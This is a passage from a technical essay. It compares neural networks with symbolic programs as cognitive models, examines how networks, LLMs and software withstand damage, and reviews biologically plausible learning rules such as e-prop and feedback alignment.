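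An RNN with one or two units has a small memory, but it has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in a hand-made model. It therefore needs more data, and it outperformed the hand-made models only with 500 to 3,000 choices per subject. To reduce the amount of data needed, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on all the subjects and then distilled it into a tiny network for each one. In the mouse task, this cut the requirement from 3,000 choices to 350.

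The RNNs that best fitted human behaviour were larger, with 5 to 20 units in three tasks of about 900 to 2,000 participants each. RNNs with two to four units still fitted better than hand-made models that tracked the same number of variables. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) gives a similar result for another human task. On a measure of fit where higher is better, a hand-made model scored 0.22, a tiny RNN 0.31 and the best larger network 0.39.

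A one-unit network's whole memory is one number, so researchers can plot how each outcome changes it. For one monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the network towards having no preference, as in standard models of reward learning. But the learning rate also depended on how strong the monkey's current preference was, and none of the hand-made models included this.

A two-unit network updated values in a more surprising way. Suppose a monkey values two options at 0.8 and 0.3, chooses the first and gets nothing. In a standard model, the 0.8 falls towards 0, but in the network it falls towards 0.3, the value of the other option. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a hand-made model, the model predicted choices almost as well as the network did. The researchers had in effect turned part of the network into a program, but they had to choose what to plot, recognise the pattern and write the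 rule themselves.

### Evolved programs against networks

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to write these rules automatically. For humans, rats and fruit flies, the Python programs it found fitted the data better than the best hand-made models. Neural networks still performed better. In an earlier report on the rat data, Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues reported that a simple neural network clearly outperformed the discovered programs.

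Several of the same researchers narrowed this gap with DataDIVER, a system that uses AlphaEvolve. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) applied it to five datasets. AlphaEvolve searched for programs using data from half of the subjects, and the researchers tested the resulting programs on the other half. They measured fit as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the subjects' actual choices. The table compares the best-fitting programs with hand-made models and RNNs, in percentage points.

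| Dataset | Program's lead over the hand-made model | Program's lead over the RNN | Units in the RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 | 16 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | No significant difference | 128 |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 | 128 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 | 128 |

On average, the programs and the RNNs fitted the data equally well. Most of the improvements in fit over the hand-made models were small, but the programs' simulated choices also closely matched patterns in the real data that the hand-made models missed.

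An RNN of this type with 128 units has 3 × 128² = 49,152 weights for the connections between its units alone. Predicting a rat's behaviour may not need that many, because the researchers tried networks with 1 to 128 units and kept whichever size predicted best, even if only slightly. The RNN probably lost on the monkey data because there was too little of it to train the network well.

The programs that match the networks are not easy to read. One example keeps 20 state variables and includes several overlapping versions of the same learning rule. To measure this, Kasenberg and colleagues used Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work a program is to understand, based on its operators (such as + and =) and operands (variables and constants):

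effort = (total symbols × log₂ of distinct symbols) × (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands)

Not counting brackets, the one-line learning rule has four operators, each used once, and three distinct operands (v, alpha and r), used five times in total. Its effort is therefore (9 × log₂ 7) × (4 / 2) × (5 / 3), or about 84. On average, the best-fitting programs had an effort 12.7 times that of the hand-made models.

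DataDIVER therefore has a second stage: the language model simplifies the programs, and the system rejects any whose fit falls below a set minimum. The lowest minimum required a program to keep half of the best program's advantage in fit over the hand-made model. Programs simplified to this level took about a tenth of the effort of the best-fitting ones, and less effort than the hand-made models. Of the 58 evolved programs, simplified or not, 54 fitted significantly better than the hand-made models.

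The researchers found the simplest programs easy to understand, but they often could not understand those that kept at least 90% of the lead. This is their own judgement, and they know the subject well. Halstead effort, like the program sizes that Kohler and colleagues used, does not measure whether names are meaningful.

### What readers learned from the programs

In the human data, people chose between four keys, each worth between 1 and 100 points. Under the standard learning rule, a reward has a lasting effect on the estimated value of the key that produced it. For example, if a key's estimated value is 50, the learning rate is 0.3 and the next two rewards are 80 and 40, the estimate rises to 59 and then falls to 53.3. If the first reward had been 50 instead of 80, the estimate would have ended at 47.

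In the evolved programs, the latest reward replaces the old value, so the key ends at 40 in both cases. The values of the other keys drift towards a recent average of all rewards, and the 80 raises that average. An older high reward should therefore make a person more likely to switch to another key, even if the reward came from the current one. Kasenberg and colleagues checked this prediction against the data and confirmed it. The most recent reward encouraged people to repeat their choice, but rewards from two to ten trials earlier encouraged them to switch.

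Two of the programs also contained a habit variable that could reset to zero after a single different choice. Standard models predict that the longer someone has repeated a choice, the more likely they are to return to it after one switch. In the data, this was true only for runs of up to about five choices. After longer runs, people became less likely to return.

For the monkeys, eight of the nine simplified programs separated the appeal of a new image from the reward the monkey expected from it. Earlier models combined the two in a single value, so interest in a new image had to fade at the same rate as the memory of a reward. As a result, these models underestimated how often monkeys first tried new images.

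These findings are more specific than a good score, and anyone can test them without trusting the method that produced them. The tiny RNNs led to the same kind of finding, but only after researchers interpreted the networks. The rule is already written out in a DataDIVER program, though readers still have to work out which parts matter.

### The network behind the program

DataDIVER replaces a small opaque network with a readable program, but finding that program takes a much larger opaque network. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the edits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the simplified programs for clarity. For each dataset, the researchers ran AlphaEvolve 12 times for 100,000 steps. If each step produced 500 tokens, and each token took as many operations as estimated earlier for Mistral Large 4, these runs would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting those used to fit each program to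 the data. Each run still covers far fewer candidates than the 5.9 × 10¹⁴ possible programs with ten slots, and the programs it finds are much longer than ten slots.

Once the search is over, people can run the program, read it and check its score without Gemini. The researchers also didn't have to trust Gemini's rewriting, because they accepted a new version only if it gave the same outputs as the old one on 100 short sequences of random inputs. This is a good test, but it can't prove that the two versions always agree.

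*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that a search guided by a language model inherits biases from the model's training data. It may, for example, keep returning to mechanisms that are already common in the literature. Familiar code can also mislead the reader. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for the human data, they thought the chosen key's value changed gradually, as in the standard rule. They then used ablation, which researchers more often apply to networks. They automatically deleted lines, set results to 0 or 1 and removed operations, then measured how much worse the program fitted. This showed that the latest reward could replace the old value.

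Another problem is that different programs can predict the same choices. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) compared searches that used only people's choices with searches that also used what they said while choosing. For 69.4% of participants, the extra information led to a program with a different kind of mechanism. For those people, the program based on choices alone was clear but may well have described the wrong mechanism.

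Networks and programs can also suggest different mechanisms for similar behaviour. In a four-option task much like the one in DataDIVER's human dataset, Ji-An and colleagues found that rewards sometimes lowered the value of the options a person hadn't chosen. In the evolved programs, higher rewards raise the value of those options. The two analyses define value differently, so the findings may not contradict each other, but a good fit to choices can't show which mechanism is correct. Kasenberg and colleagues call their programs candidate hypotheses and suggest testing them with very different experiments. For instance, if a monkey's brain tracks novelty separately from reward, recordings of its neurons might show two distinct signals.

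## How networks and programs respond to damage

The hand-built adder goes wrong when it loses a single unit, so being a neural network doesn't guarantee graceful degradation. Networks that survive damage usually have redundancy (several parts that do the same job), attractors (states that the network returns to after a small disturbance), or both.

### A sturdier adder

Replacing each of the adder's three inner units with k identical copies, and dividing the copies' outgoing weights by k, adds redundancy to the adder without changing the intact network's answers. Rounding the carry and the sum bit, each to 1 if it is above one half and to 0 otherwise, gives the adder attractors.

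Now suppose m copies of relu(t − 1) stop working. Before rounding, the new carry is:

carry = (1 − m/k) × relu(t − 1) − relu(t − 2)

When all three inputs are 1, this is 2(1 − m/k) − 1, or 1 − 2m/k. It rounds to 1, the right answer, only if m is less than k/4. With 20 copies of each unit, the adder therefore survives the loss of four copies of relu(t − 1) but not five. The limit is also k/4 for relu(t − 2), but k/6 for relu(t). If the failures are spread evenly over the three kinds of unit, every output shrinks by the same fraction, and the adder survives the loss of almost half its units.

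This protection takes k times as many units and k times as much arithmetic. With only one copy of each unit, losing any one unit makes some sums wrong, even with rounding.

Redundancy works only with rounding. Suppose one of the 20 copies of relu(t − 1) has failed and the carry isn't rounded. A place with two ones then produces a carry of 0.95. If each of the next places has a single one, the carry shrinks by another 5% at each one, and by the fourteenth place it is 0.49, closer to 0 than to 1. Rounding resets the carry to 1 at every place, so the error never builds up.

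The rounding step can fail too. If the adder has only one, losing it removes this protection however many copies the other units have.

### Memories that survive lost connections

Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, tested both kinds of protection in trained networks. They used backpropagation through time to train about 2,000 recurrent neural networks to remember an object for one to four seconds and then pick it out from several. On half the trials, a distracting object appeared midway through the wait. The researchers compared the networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one monkey doing the same task.

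Some of the RNNs had ordinary weights, which stay fixed after training. In these networks, each object had its own attractor, and the hidden state soon returned to it after the distractor pushed the state away. Other RNNs had short-term synaptic plasticity, in which the strength of each connection also changes temporarily during a trial. In one version, the change depends on how active the sending unit has recently been. The networks with plasticity stored the memory mostly in their connections, and the activity of their units carried little information about the object during a long wait. The information in the activity of the monkey's neurons dropped similarly.

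Both kinds coped with the distractor. When the researchers removed connections at random, the plastic networks still performed well with as many as half of their connections gone, while the fixed-weight networks got much worse after losing only 10% to 20%. An attractor can correct a disturbed state, but the weights create the attractor, so damage to them can move or destroy it. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that the fixed-weight networks depend on finely tuned weights to keep their attractors in the right places.

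Networks can also survive such damage without short-term plasticity. The researchers trained LSTMs and GRUs, two common RNN designs that lack it but have learned gates to control what the memory keeps. These were the most robust of the six types tested, although their activity was less like the monkey's.

The plastic networks coped better with lost connections, but the ordinary fixed-weight networks tended to cope better with random noise in the units' activity. Lost connections may matter more in a brain, since Kozachkov and colleagues report that in some sensory and motor areas, up to 40% of the synapses on dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) turn over every five days.

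### Holding a position steady

Rounding can remove a small error in the carry because the carry has only two valid values, but many quantities have a continuous range of valid values. When a goldfish looks to one side, a group of about 40 neurons holds the position of the fish's eyes by feeding its activity back to itself. If the stored position slips from 20 degrees to 19, rounding can't correct the error, because 19 is also a valid position.

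The feedback must therefore be very precise. Let w be the share of the stored position that the feedback reproduces, and let τ be the time over which a signal fades without feedback. In a simple model, the position drifts with a time constant of:

T = τ / |1 − w|

An error in the feedback makes the stored position shrink if w is below 1 and grow if w is above 1. The time constant is how long the position takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value or grow to about 2.7 times that value. With τ at 0.1 seconds, a w of 0.9 gives a time constant of one second and a w of 0.99 gives ten seconds. The time constant in goldfish averages 66 seconds, which would require w to be within about 0.15% of 1.

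In *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011) simulated this system with 40 neurons and removed one at random. They then let the network relearn for 20 simulated minutes, using a rule driven by small corrective eye movements, while random noise kept disturbing its weights. The table gives averages over 30 simulated networks. The error is the typical difference between the position fed back and the true position, over a range of 100 degrees.

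| Network | Error (degrees) | Time constant (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.129 | 41.4 |
| One neuron removed | 0.824 | 30.8 |
| After relearning | 0.513 | 51.3 |

Losing 2.5% of the neurons made the error more than six times as large. The effect on drift is less clear because the confidence intervals for 41.4 and 30.8 seconds overlap. The damaged network's average is also still within the range for real goldfish. Relearning restored only part of the lost accuracy, and the confidence intervals for that comparison overlap too. The networks also tended to drift away from the centre afterwards instead of towards it.

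A larger disturbance gave a clearer result. Random changes of about 30% to the weights raised the error to 2.156 degrees and cut the time constant to 10.6 seconds. After relearning without further noise, the error fell to 0.671 degrees and the time constant rose to 98.7 seconds, longer than in the original network. Relearning can therefore repair damage that neither redundancy nor an attractor absorbs, but it takes time and needs a signal that shows which way the output is wrong.

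### A few neurons that matter too much

Much larger networks can also depend on very small parts. In 2019, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues found that a single wrong bit in one weight could ruin most of the image classifiers they tested. The damage depends largely on how the computer stores numbers. In a common 32-bit format, changing one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which swamps everything else the network computes. In an 8-bit whole-number format, one wrong bit can change a weight by at most about half of its full range. The weakness is partly a matter of implementation, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said of resistance to damage in general.

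The storage format doesn't explain a more recent result. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest sets of neurons that language models could not do without, in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens each time. These are some of their results on text from Wikipedia:

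| Model | Neurons switched off | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The researchers counted 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-weight model. Without three of them, it scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, even though some of the tests were lenient. The coding test, for example, gave credit for any answer that contained recognisable code, even if the code didn't work. Using higher numerical precision made almost no difference in the three small models they checked.

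The same large models were much less sensitive to random damage. When Qin and colleagues switched off up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models with about 70 billion weights, perplexity rose only gradually. So a network can degrade gradually under typical damage and still fail when it loses a few particular parts. Averaging the effects of random losses would almost never reveal those parts.

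The critical neurons can also compensate for one another. In a Llama model with one billion weights, Qin and colleagues switched off every combination of its four critical neurons. Perplexity started at 17.9 and stayed below 25 when any three of the four were off. With all four off, it rose to 1.6 million. The 20-copy adder has a similar threshold. Losing four copies of relu(t − 1) changes none of its answers, but losing a fifth makes it fail whenever all three inputs are 1. Redundancy can therefore make damage harder to notice until it is severe.

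Other researchers had already found "super weights", single weights whose removal does similar harm. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed previously identified super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights, removing two raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Removing super weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but the model still answered 60.5% of four-choice science questions correctly, compared with 73.3% before. The same damage can therefore appear much more severe on one test than on another.

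In five other models, removing two weights had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. The experiment shows that a weight can be very large without being critical, but it is weak evidence for their conclusion. They chose the weights in those models only by size, while the earlier work had looked for weights that cause unusually large activations, so they may have missed super weights. In one of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 12 to about 400 when Qin and colleagues switched off 11 neurons.

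### Random changes to programs

People often call programs brittle because one wrong character can stop them from running. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how often a random change really breaks a program. They used 22 programs, including four sorting programs and 14 pieces of production software such as grep, a text-search tool. Each change copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code, or did the same to instructions in the compiled code. They called a change neutral if the altered program still compiled and passed all its tests. The robustness of a program is then:

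robustness = neutral variants / all variants

They changed only code that the tests run, since changes elsewhere would pass automatically. They also counted variants that compiled to the same instructions as one, to limit the effect of trivial edits.

On average, 36.8% of the changes were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The Python adder shows how a change can be neutral. Swapping the lines `c = 0` and `out = []` makes no difference, and neither does swapping the line that computes the new carry with the one that stores the sum bit. But swapping the two lines that compute the sum bit and the carry makes the program use the new carry too early, so it calculates 1 + 1 incorrectly.

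Passing the tests shows only that a program gave acceptable results on the inputs someone tried. Suppose a change deletes the line that updates the carry in the Python adder. The program still correctly adds 1 and 2, or 4 and 3, because neither sum needs a carry. A test suite made of such sums would run every remaining line and pass, so the change would count as neutral even though the program could no longer add 1 and 1.

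Schulte and colleagues gave a bubble-sort program a deliberately weak test suite, which checked only that it compiled and ran without crashing, and 84.8% of the program's variants passed. Some of the highest figures for production software probably also reflect weak tests. For example, 90.4% of changes to the compiled code of an image library were neutral, but its tests covered only 15.4% of its statements.

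The figures for the sorting programs are more trustworthy, because their tests ran every statement and the correct output is easy to define. Between 21% and 30% of changes to these programs were neutral. The researchers checked 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 were valid sorting programs. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary work. Most of the others had redundant conditions or returned from a function in a different way.

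Roughly a quarter of single changes to these small programs do no harm, and the rest break something. The programs are therefore fairly brittle, though less so than their stereotype. These results are hard to compare with those for networks because the scale of the damage is so different. One line is about 3% of bubble sort, which has 34 lines of C, while one neuron is a billionth of the largest model that Qin and colleagues tested. The eye-position network is a closer match because it lost one neuron out of 40, and its error also rose sharply.

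Programs do much worse when random changes accumulate. About 26% of changes to the compiled insertion-sort program were neutral. If each new change had the same chance of being neutral, the chance that ten random changes would all be neutral would be 0.26¹⁰, or about one in 700,000. Schulte and colleagues did produce working versions of insertion sort that were 250 changes away from the original, but they tested after every change and threw away the failures. Their experiment shows that there are many ways to write a working sort, but it doesn't show that a program can withstand 250 random faults.

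This variety can be useful. The researchers put bugs into 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, holding back the tests that would reveal the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to pass the held-back test. Someone would still need that test to know which variant to choose.

Engineers can also add redundancy to programs. In n-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the versions' outputs. This protects the system if the versions fail on different inputs, but Schulte and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately written programs often fail together. Identical copies of a flawed design all give the same wrong answer. The k copies in the adder, for example, protect it from broken units but not from a badly chosen weight that they all share.

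### When other parts take over

Redundancy makes ablation an unreliable way to find out what a part does, because a part can do important work and still have a backup. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with a small formula, which in Python could be:

```python
x = u                        # normally does all the work
backup = 0 if x == u else u
y = x + backup
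```

If u is 5, then x is 5, the backup is 0 and the output y is 5. Setting x to 0 makes the backup 5, so the output is still 5. Setting only the backup to 0 changes nothing, because it is already 0. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0, so someone who tested one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 7 billion weights, tested on 1,209 prompts about facts. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output from an unrelated prompt and measured how far the score fell.

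For most layers, disabling the layer lowered the preferred answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers may also have depended on its output. When the researchers disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late layers normally lower the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less when the earlier contribution was missing. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly added 1.0 to the score would seem, when disabled, to add only about 0.3.

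It isn't clear why a model would learn to do this. One earlier suggestion was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break some parts by accident, which would make backups useful.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models and for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They used ordinary text instead of only factual prompts. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model gave the right token a higher score without the head than with it.

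Some of this "repair" doesn't involve a backup at all. Before a transformer produces its final scores, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the change in normalisation raises the remaining scores by 2%:

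1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79

The score falls by only 0.21, although no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30% of self-repair.

A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant. A large effect is more informative, but it may come from the unnatural activity that ablation creates, or from a general-purpose part that many tasks need. For example, the three neurons that Qwen2.5-72B can't function without are necessary for answering geography questions, but they aren't specific to geography.

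Researchers can avoid some of these errors by holding later parts at their normal values when they remove a part. This shows the part's direct contribution because later parts can't compensate for the removal, but it misses any effect the part has by passing information to later layers. Researchers can also remove several parts at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four.

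## Learning rules that a brain could carry out

Kozachkov and colleagues compared their memory networks with a monkey's brain, but they trained the networks with backpropagation through time (BPTT), which a brain very probably doesn't use, so their comparison is weak evidence about how brains learn. To defend the claim that networks learn in roughly the way brains do, someone has to find a learning rule that real neurons could follow and that works nearly as well as BPTT.

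### Why BPTT is implausible

A biologically plausible learning rule has to meet at least three conditions. It must change each synapse (a connection between two neurons) according to signals available at that synapse, work without the brain storing a complete record of its past activity, and send no error signal backward in time. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how networks compute and learn, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) add other requirements, such as that the rule should work for neurons that fire in all-or-nothing spikes.

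Let h[t] be the hidden state at step t, and let δ[t] be the rate at which the loss changes as h[t] changes. BPTT computes δ from the last step to the first:

δ[t] = direct effect of h[t] on the loss + J[t]ᵀ δ[t+1]

The matrix J[t] contains the effect of each number in h[t] on each number in h[t+1], and the ᵀ flips it so that errors pass from later numbers to earlier ones. This second term breaks all three conditions. Computing δ[t] requires δ[t+1], so the errors have to travel back from the end. J[t] depends on the neurons' activity at step t, so the network has to store that activity too. The error also reaches a neuron backward through its outgoing connections, although synapses mostly carry signals one way.

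An example network has two units, A and B. Unit A receives an input through a weight w of 0.5 and keeps 80% of its value from one step to the next. Unit B receives 0.4 times A's previous value. The network outputs A + B only at the second step.

| Step | Input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the target is 1, the error (output minus target) is −0.4. With half the squared error as the loss, δ is −0.4 for both units at step 2. For A at step 1, δ is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.48. This is also the gradient for w, because the input was 1 at the first step and 0 at the second. The gradient is negative, so raising w would lower the loss.

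### An exact method that runs forward

Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which dates from 1989, finds the same gradient without going back. At each step, it updates a record of how every weight has affected every number in the hidden state so far:

ε[t] = direct effect of the weights on h[t] + J[t−1] ε[t−1]

For w, the record after the first step is (1, 0), because raising w by a small amount raises A by the same amount and doesn't yet affect B. After the second step it is (0.8, 0.4). Multiplying the sum of these two entries by the error gives −0.4 × (0.8 + 0.4) = −0.48, as before.

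The drawback of RTRL is the amount of memory and computation it needs, which Millidge (2025) calculates in *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks*. A fully connected network of n units has n² weights, and RTRL tracks the effect of each weight on n units, so it stores n³ numbers. Updating them takes about n⁴ multiplications per step. With 1,000 units, RTRL stores a billion numbers and performs about a trillion multiplications per step, while running the network takes only about a million. BPTT would have to store about a million steps of history to use as much memory. RTRL also isn't local, because each synapse would need information about its effect on every neuron in the network.

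### E-prop

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, derived a cheaper rule called e-prop, short for eligibility propagation. They first rewrote the gradient for the weight W_ji, which connects neuron i to neuron j:

gradient = Σ_t L_j[t] × e_ji[t]

The eligibility trace e_ji[t] measures how much the weight has affected neuron j's output at step t, counting only effects that passed through j's own internal state. The learning signal L_j[t] measures how much a change in that output would change the loss. The rule changes the weight by −η times the sum of L_j[t] e_ji[t] over all steps, where η is the learning rate.

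To derive the formula, start with BPTT's version, which adds up the effect of the weight on neuron j's state at each step times the effect of that state on the loss. The state can affect the loss in two ways, through j's output at that step or through j's own next state. The next state has the same two routes, so one can keep expanding until every term contains the effect of j's output at some step. Collecting the terms for each step gives L_j[t] times a factor that depends only on j's past. The network can update this factor as it runs:

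ε_ji[t] = (effect of j's last state on its present state) × ε_ji[t−1] + direct effect of the weight

Multiplying ε_ji[t] by the effect of j's state on its output gives the trace e_ji[t].

So far nothing is missing from the gradient. The trouble is that the exact learning signal depends on the future, because neuron j's output can influence other neurons, which affect the loss later. E-prop drops these indirect effects. It replaces L_j[t] with the present errors at the network's outputs, each multiplied by a feedback weight:

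L_j[t] = Σ_k B_jk (output_k[t] − target_k[t])

In the example, the trace for w is 1 at the first step and 0.8 × 1 + 0 = 0.8 at the second. There is no output error at the first step, so the learning signals are 0 and −0.4. The e-prop estimate is:

0 × 1 + (−0.4) × 0.8 = −0.32

The true gradient is −0.48. The estimate omits the −0.16 effect through unit B, which an exact learning signal would have included at step 1, but it has the right sign. With a learning rate of 0.5, w rises to 0.66 and the output from 0.6 to about 0.79.

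The sign isn't always right. If A's connection to B were −1.2 instead of 0.4, raising w would lower the output, because the effect through B would outweigh the direct one. E-prop would raise w anyway and increase the error.

The neurons that Bellec and colleagues use are harder to differentiate than A and B, because a neuron either fires or doesn't, and a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't affect which happens. The researchers therefore use a stand-in for the slope, which is largest when the neuron is close to firing. They also test three kinds of feedback weight. The first copies the network's output weights, which is implausible in a brain because there is no obvious way for one synapse to match the strength of another. The second is random and fixed, and the third starts out random and changes by a local rule.

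Both parts of e-prop have counterparts in the brain. Synapses keep short-lived chemical traces of recent activity, for example in calcium levels, and signals such as dopamine carry information about results to different groups of neurons. This doesn't show that the brain combines them as e-prop does. Bellec and colleagues suggest testing whether a synapse's trace lasts longer when the receiving neuron's firing depends on more of its own past, as it should if they are right.

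### Tasks where e-prop came close to BPTT

Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on speech from 630 people. In one version of the task, a network of 800 neurons identified which of 61 speech sounds occurred in each 10-millisecond slice. In a harder version, 2,400 neurons in three stacked recurrent networks transcribed the sounds of whole sentences. E-prop performed nearly as well as BPTT on both versions.

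Another task tests memory over a longer gap. A simulated rodent runs along a track, sees cues on its left and right, and at the end must turn towards the side that had more of them. The trial lasts 2,250 milliseconds. The cues come in the first 1,050, and the network gets an error signal only in the last 150. A neuron's voltage fades with a time constant of about 20 milliseconds, so a trace based on voltage alone would disappear long before the error signal arrived.

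Some of the neurons, however, become harder to fire after each spike and take much longer to recover. If the time constant of this recovery is two seconds, about 59% of a trace remains after 1,050 milliseconds. With these neurons, e-prop reached the same accuracy as BPTT but took somewhat longer to learn. Without them, even BPTT couldn't solve the task, so success depended on the kind of neuron as well as the learning rule.

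E-prop also learned two Atari games from rewards. It reached a competitive score on Pong and, on Fishing Derby, matched standard methods that train LSTMs offline. But when Bellec and colleagues put extra layers between the recurrent network and its output in the rodent task, the version of e-prop with copied feedback weights could no longer learn the task, while BPTT still could. The neurons that stored the cues could now affect the output only through other neurons, and e-prop leaves out such indirect effects.

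### Deeper networks and late errors

Millidge's proposal is aimed at this kind of failure. He adds traces that follow a weight's effect up through the layers as well as forward in time. The trace for layer l combines its own previous value with the current trace from the layer below:

ε^l[t] = (effect of layer l's last state on its present state) × ε^l[t−1] + (effect of layer l−1 on layer l) × ε^(l−1)[t]

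This is a mathematical note with no experiments, and Millidge lists several problems himself. Each set of weights needs its own traces, which soon becomes unmanageable in a deep network. The gradient information ends up at the top layer and has to get back to the synapses where it started. He doesn't work out how large the upper traces become when every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Recording all those effects separately would take much of the memory and computation that RTRL needs.

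Timing causes a separate difficulty. Feedback alignment is a family of rules that send errors back through separate connections instead of reversing the forward ones. Most versions assume that each error arrives together with the activity it refers to. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, simulated networks in which activity, errors and weights all change continuously. If an input lasts for time T and its error arrives with a delay Δ, the useful part of the weight change is proportional to the overlap:

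useful change ∝ max(0, T − |Δ|)

An error that arrives 50 milliseconds late for a 200-millisecond input still overlaps with it for 150 milliseconds. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the network associates the error with the wrong input. On tiny images of handwritten digits, accuracy was about 70% when the error partly overlapped with its input and about 10%, the level of guessing, when there was no overlap. Deeper networks tolerated less delay when errors had to pass back layer by layer.

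In these simulations, an early error signal worked about as well as a late one. Real synapses seem to need the activity first, because it leaves a trace that a later signal acts on. Adding an eligibility trace could therefore extend the useful period after an input. Bacvanski and colleagues left this trace out of their model, and their neurons don't spike.

### How far plausible rules scale

Al Mubasher and Awad collected the largest results for each family of rules and compared them with backpropagation, which BPTT extends to sequences. Most of these results are for image recognition. ImageNet is a large set of photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a much easier set of small images.

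| Rule | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product Feedback Alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-18 network | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | about 88.9% |
| Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |

The first two rules are improved forms of feedback alignment. They avoid copying the forward weights but still send an error signal back to earlier layers. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles twice, once freely and once with a nudge towards the right answer, and each synapse learns from the difference. Forward-Forward gives each layer its own objective and sends no errors between layers, but it performs far worse on ImageNet than the rules that send them. A rule based on dendrites is competitive with backpropagation on small image sets but has no result on the full ImageNet.

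Learning rules have scaled better the closer they are to backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would revise this conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model with similar computation. They also point out that current chips suit the large matrix multiplications of backpropagation and run scattered local updates inefficiently. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the hardware.

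The table covers learning through many layers. Learning over long periods may be harder still, and Al Mubasher and Awad think the gap is widest there. No recurrent network trained with e-prop has matched a mainstream transformer at language modelling.

Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026) compared e-prop with BPTT on a recurrent task in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*. They used four learning methods to train the same network of 512 simulated spiking neurons to copy a conventional walking controller, then measured how much of a ten-second simulation the robot completed before falling.

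| Learning method | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed network, only the output weights learn | 43.7% |
| Local rule with one reward signal for all synapses | 11.2% |
| BPTT | 98.0% |
| E-prop | 100.0% |

With only three networks per method, the difference between e-prop and BPTT means little. The result for the rule with a single reward signal is more informative. That rule also uses traces, but it gives the same feedback to a synapse that helped and one that did nothing. E-prop gives each neuron its own feedback, and its weight changes pointed in almost the same direction as the true gradient (cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement).

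The robot mostly stayed upright. Its velocity differed from the commanded velocity by 0.71 metres per second on average, while the commands averaged 0.77, so it did little better than a robot standing still. With the e-prop networks, the real robot walked for three to nine seconds and fell in every trial. It also fell after a few seconds with the BPTT network, so the learning rule probably did not cause the falls.

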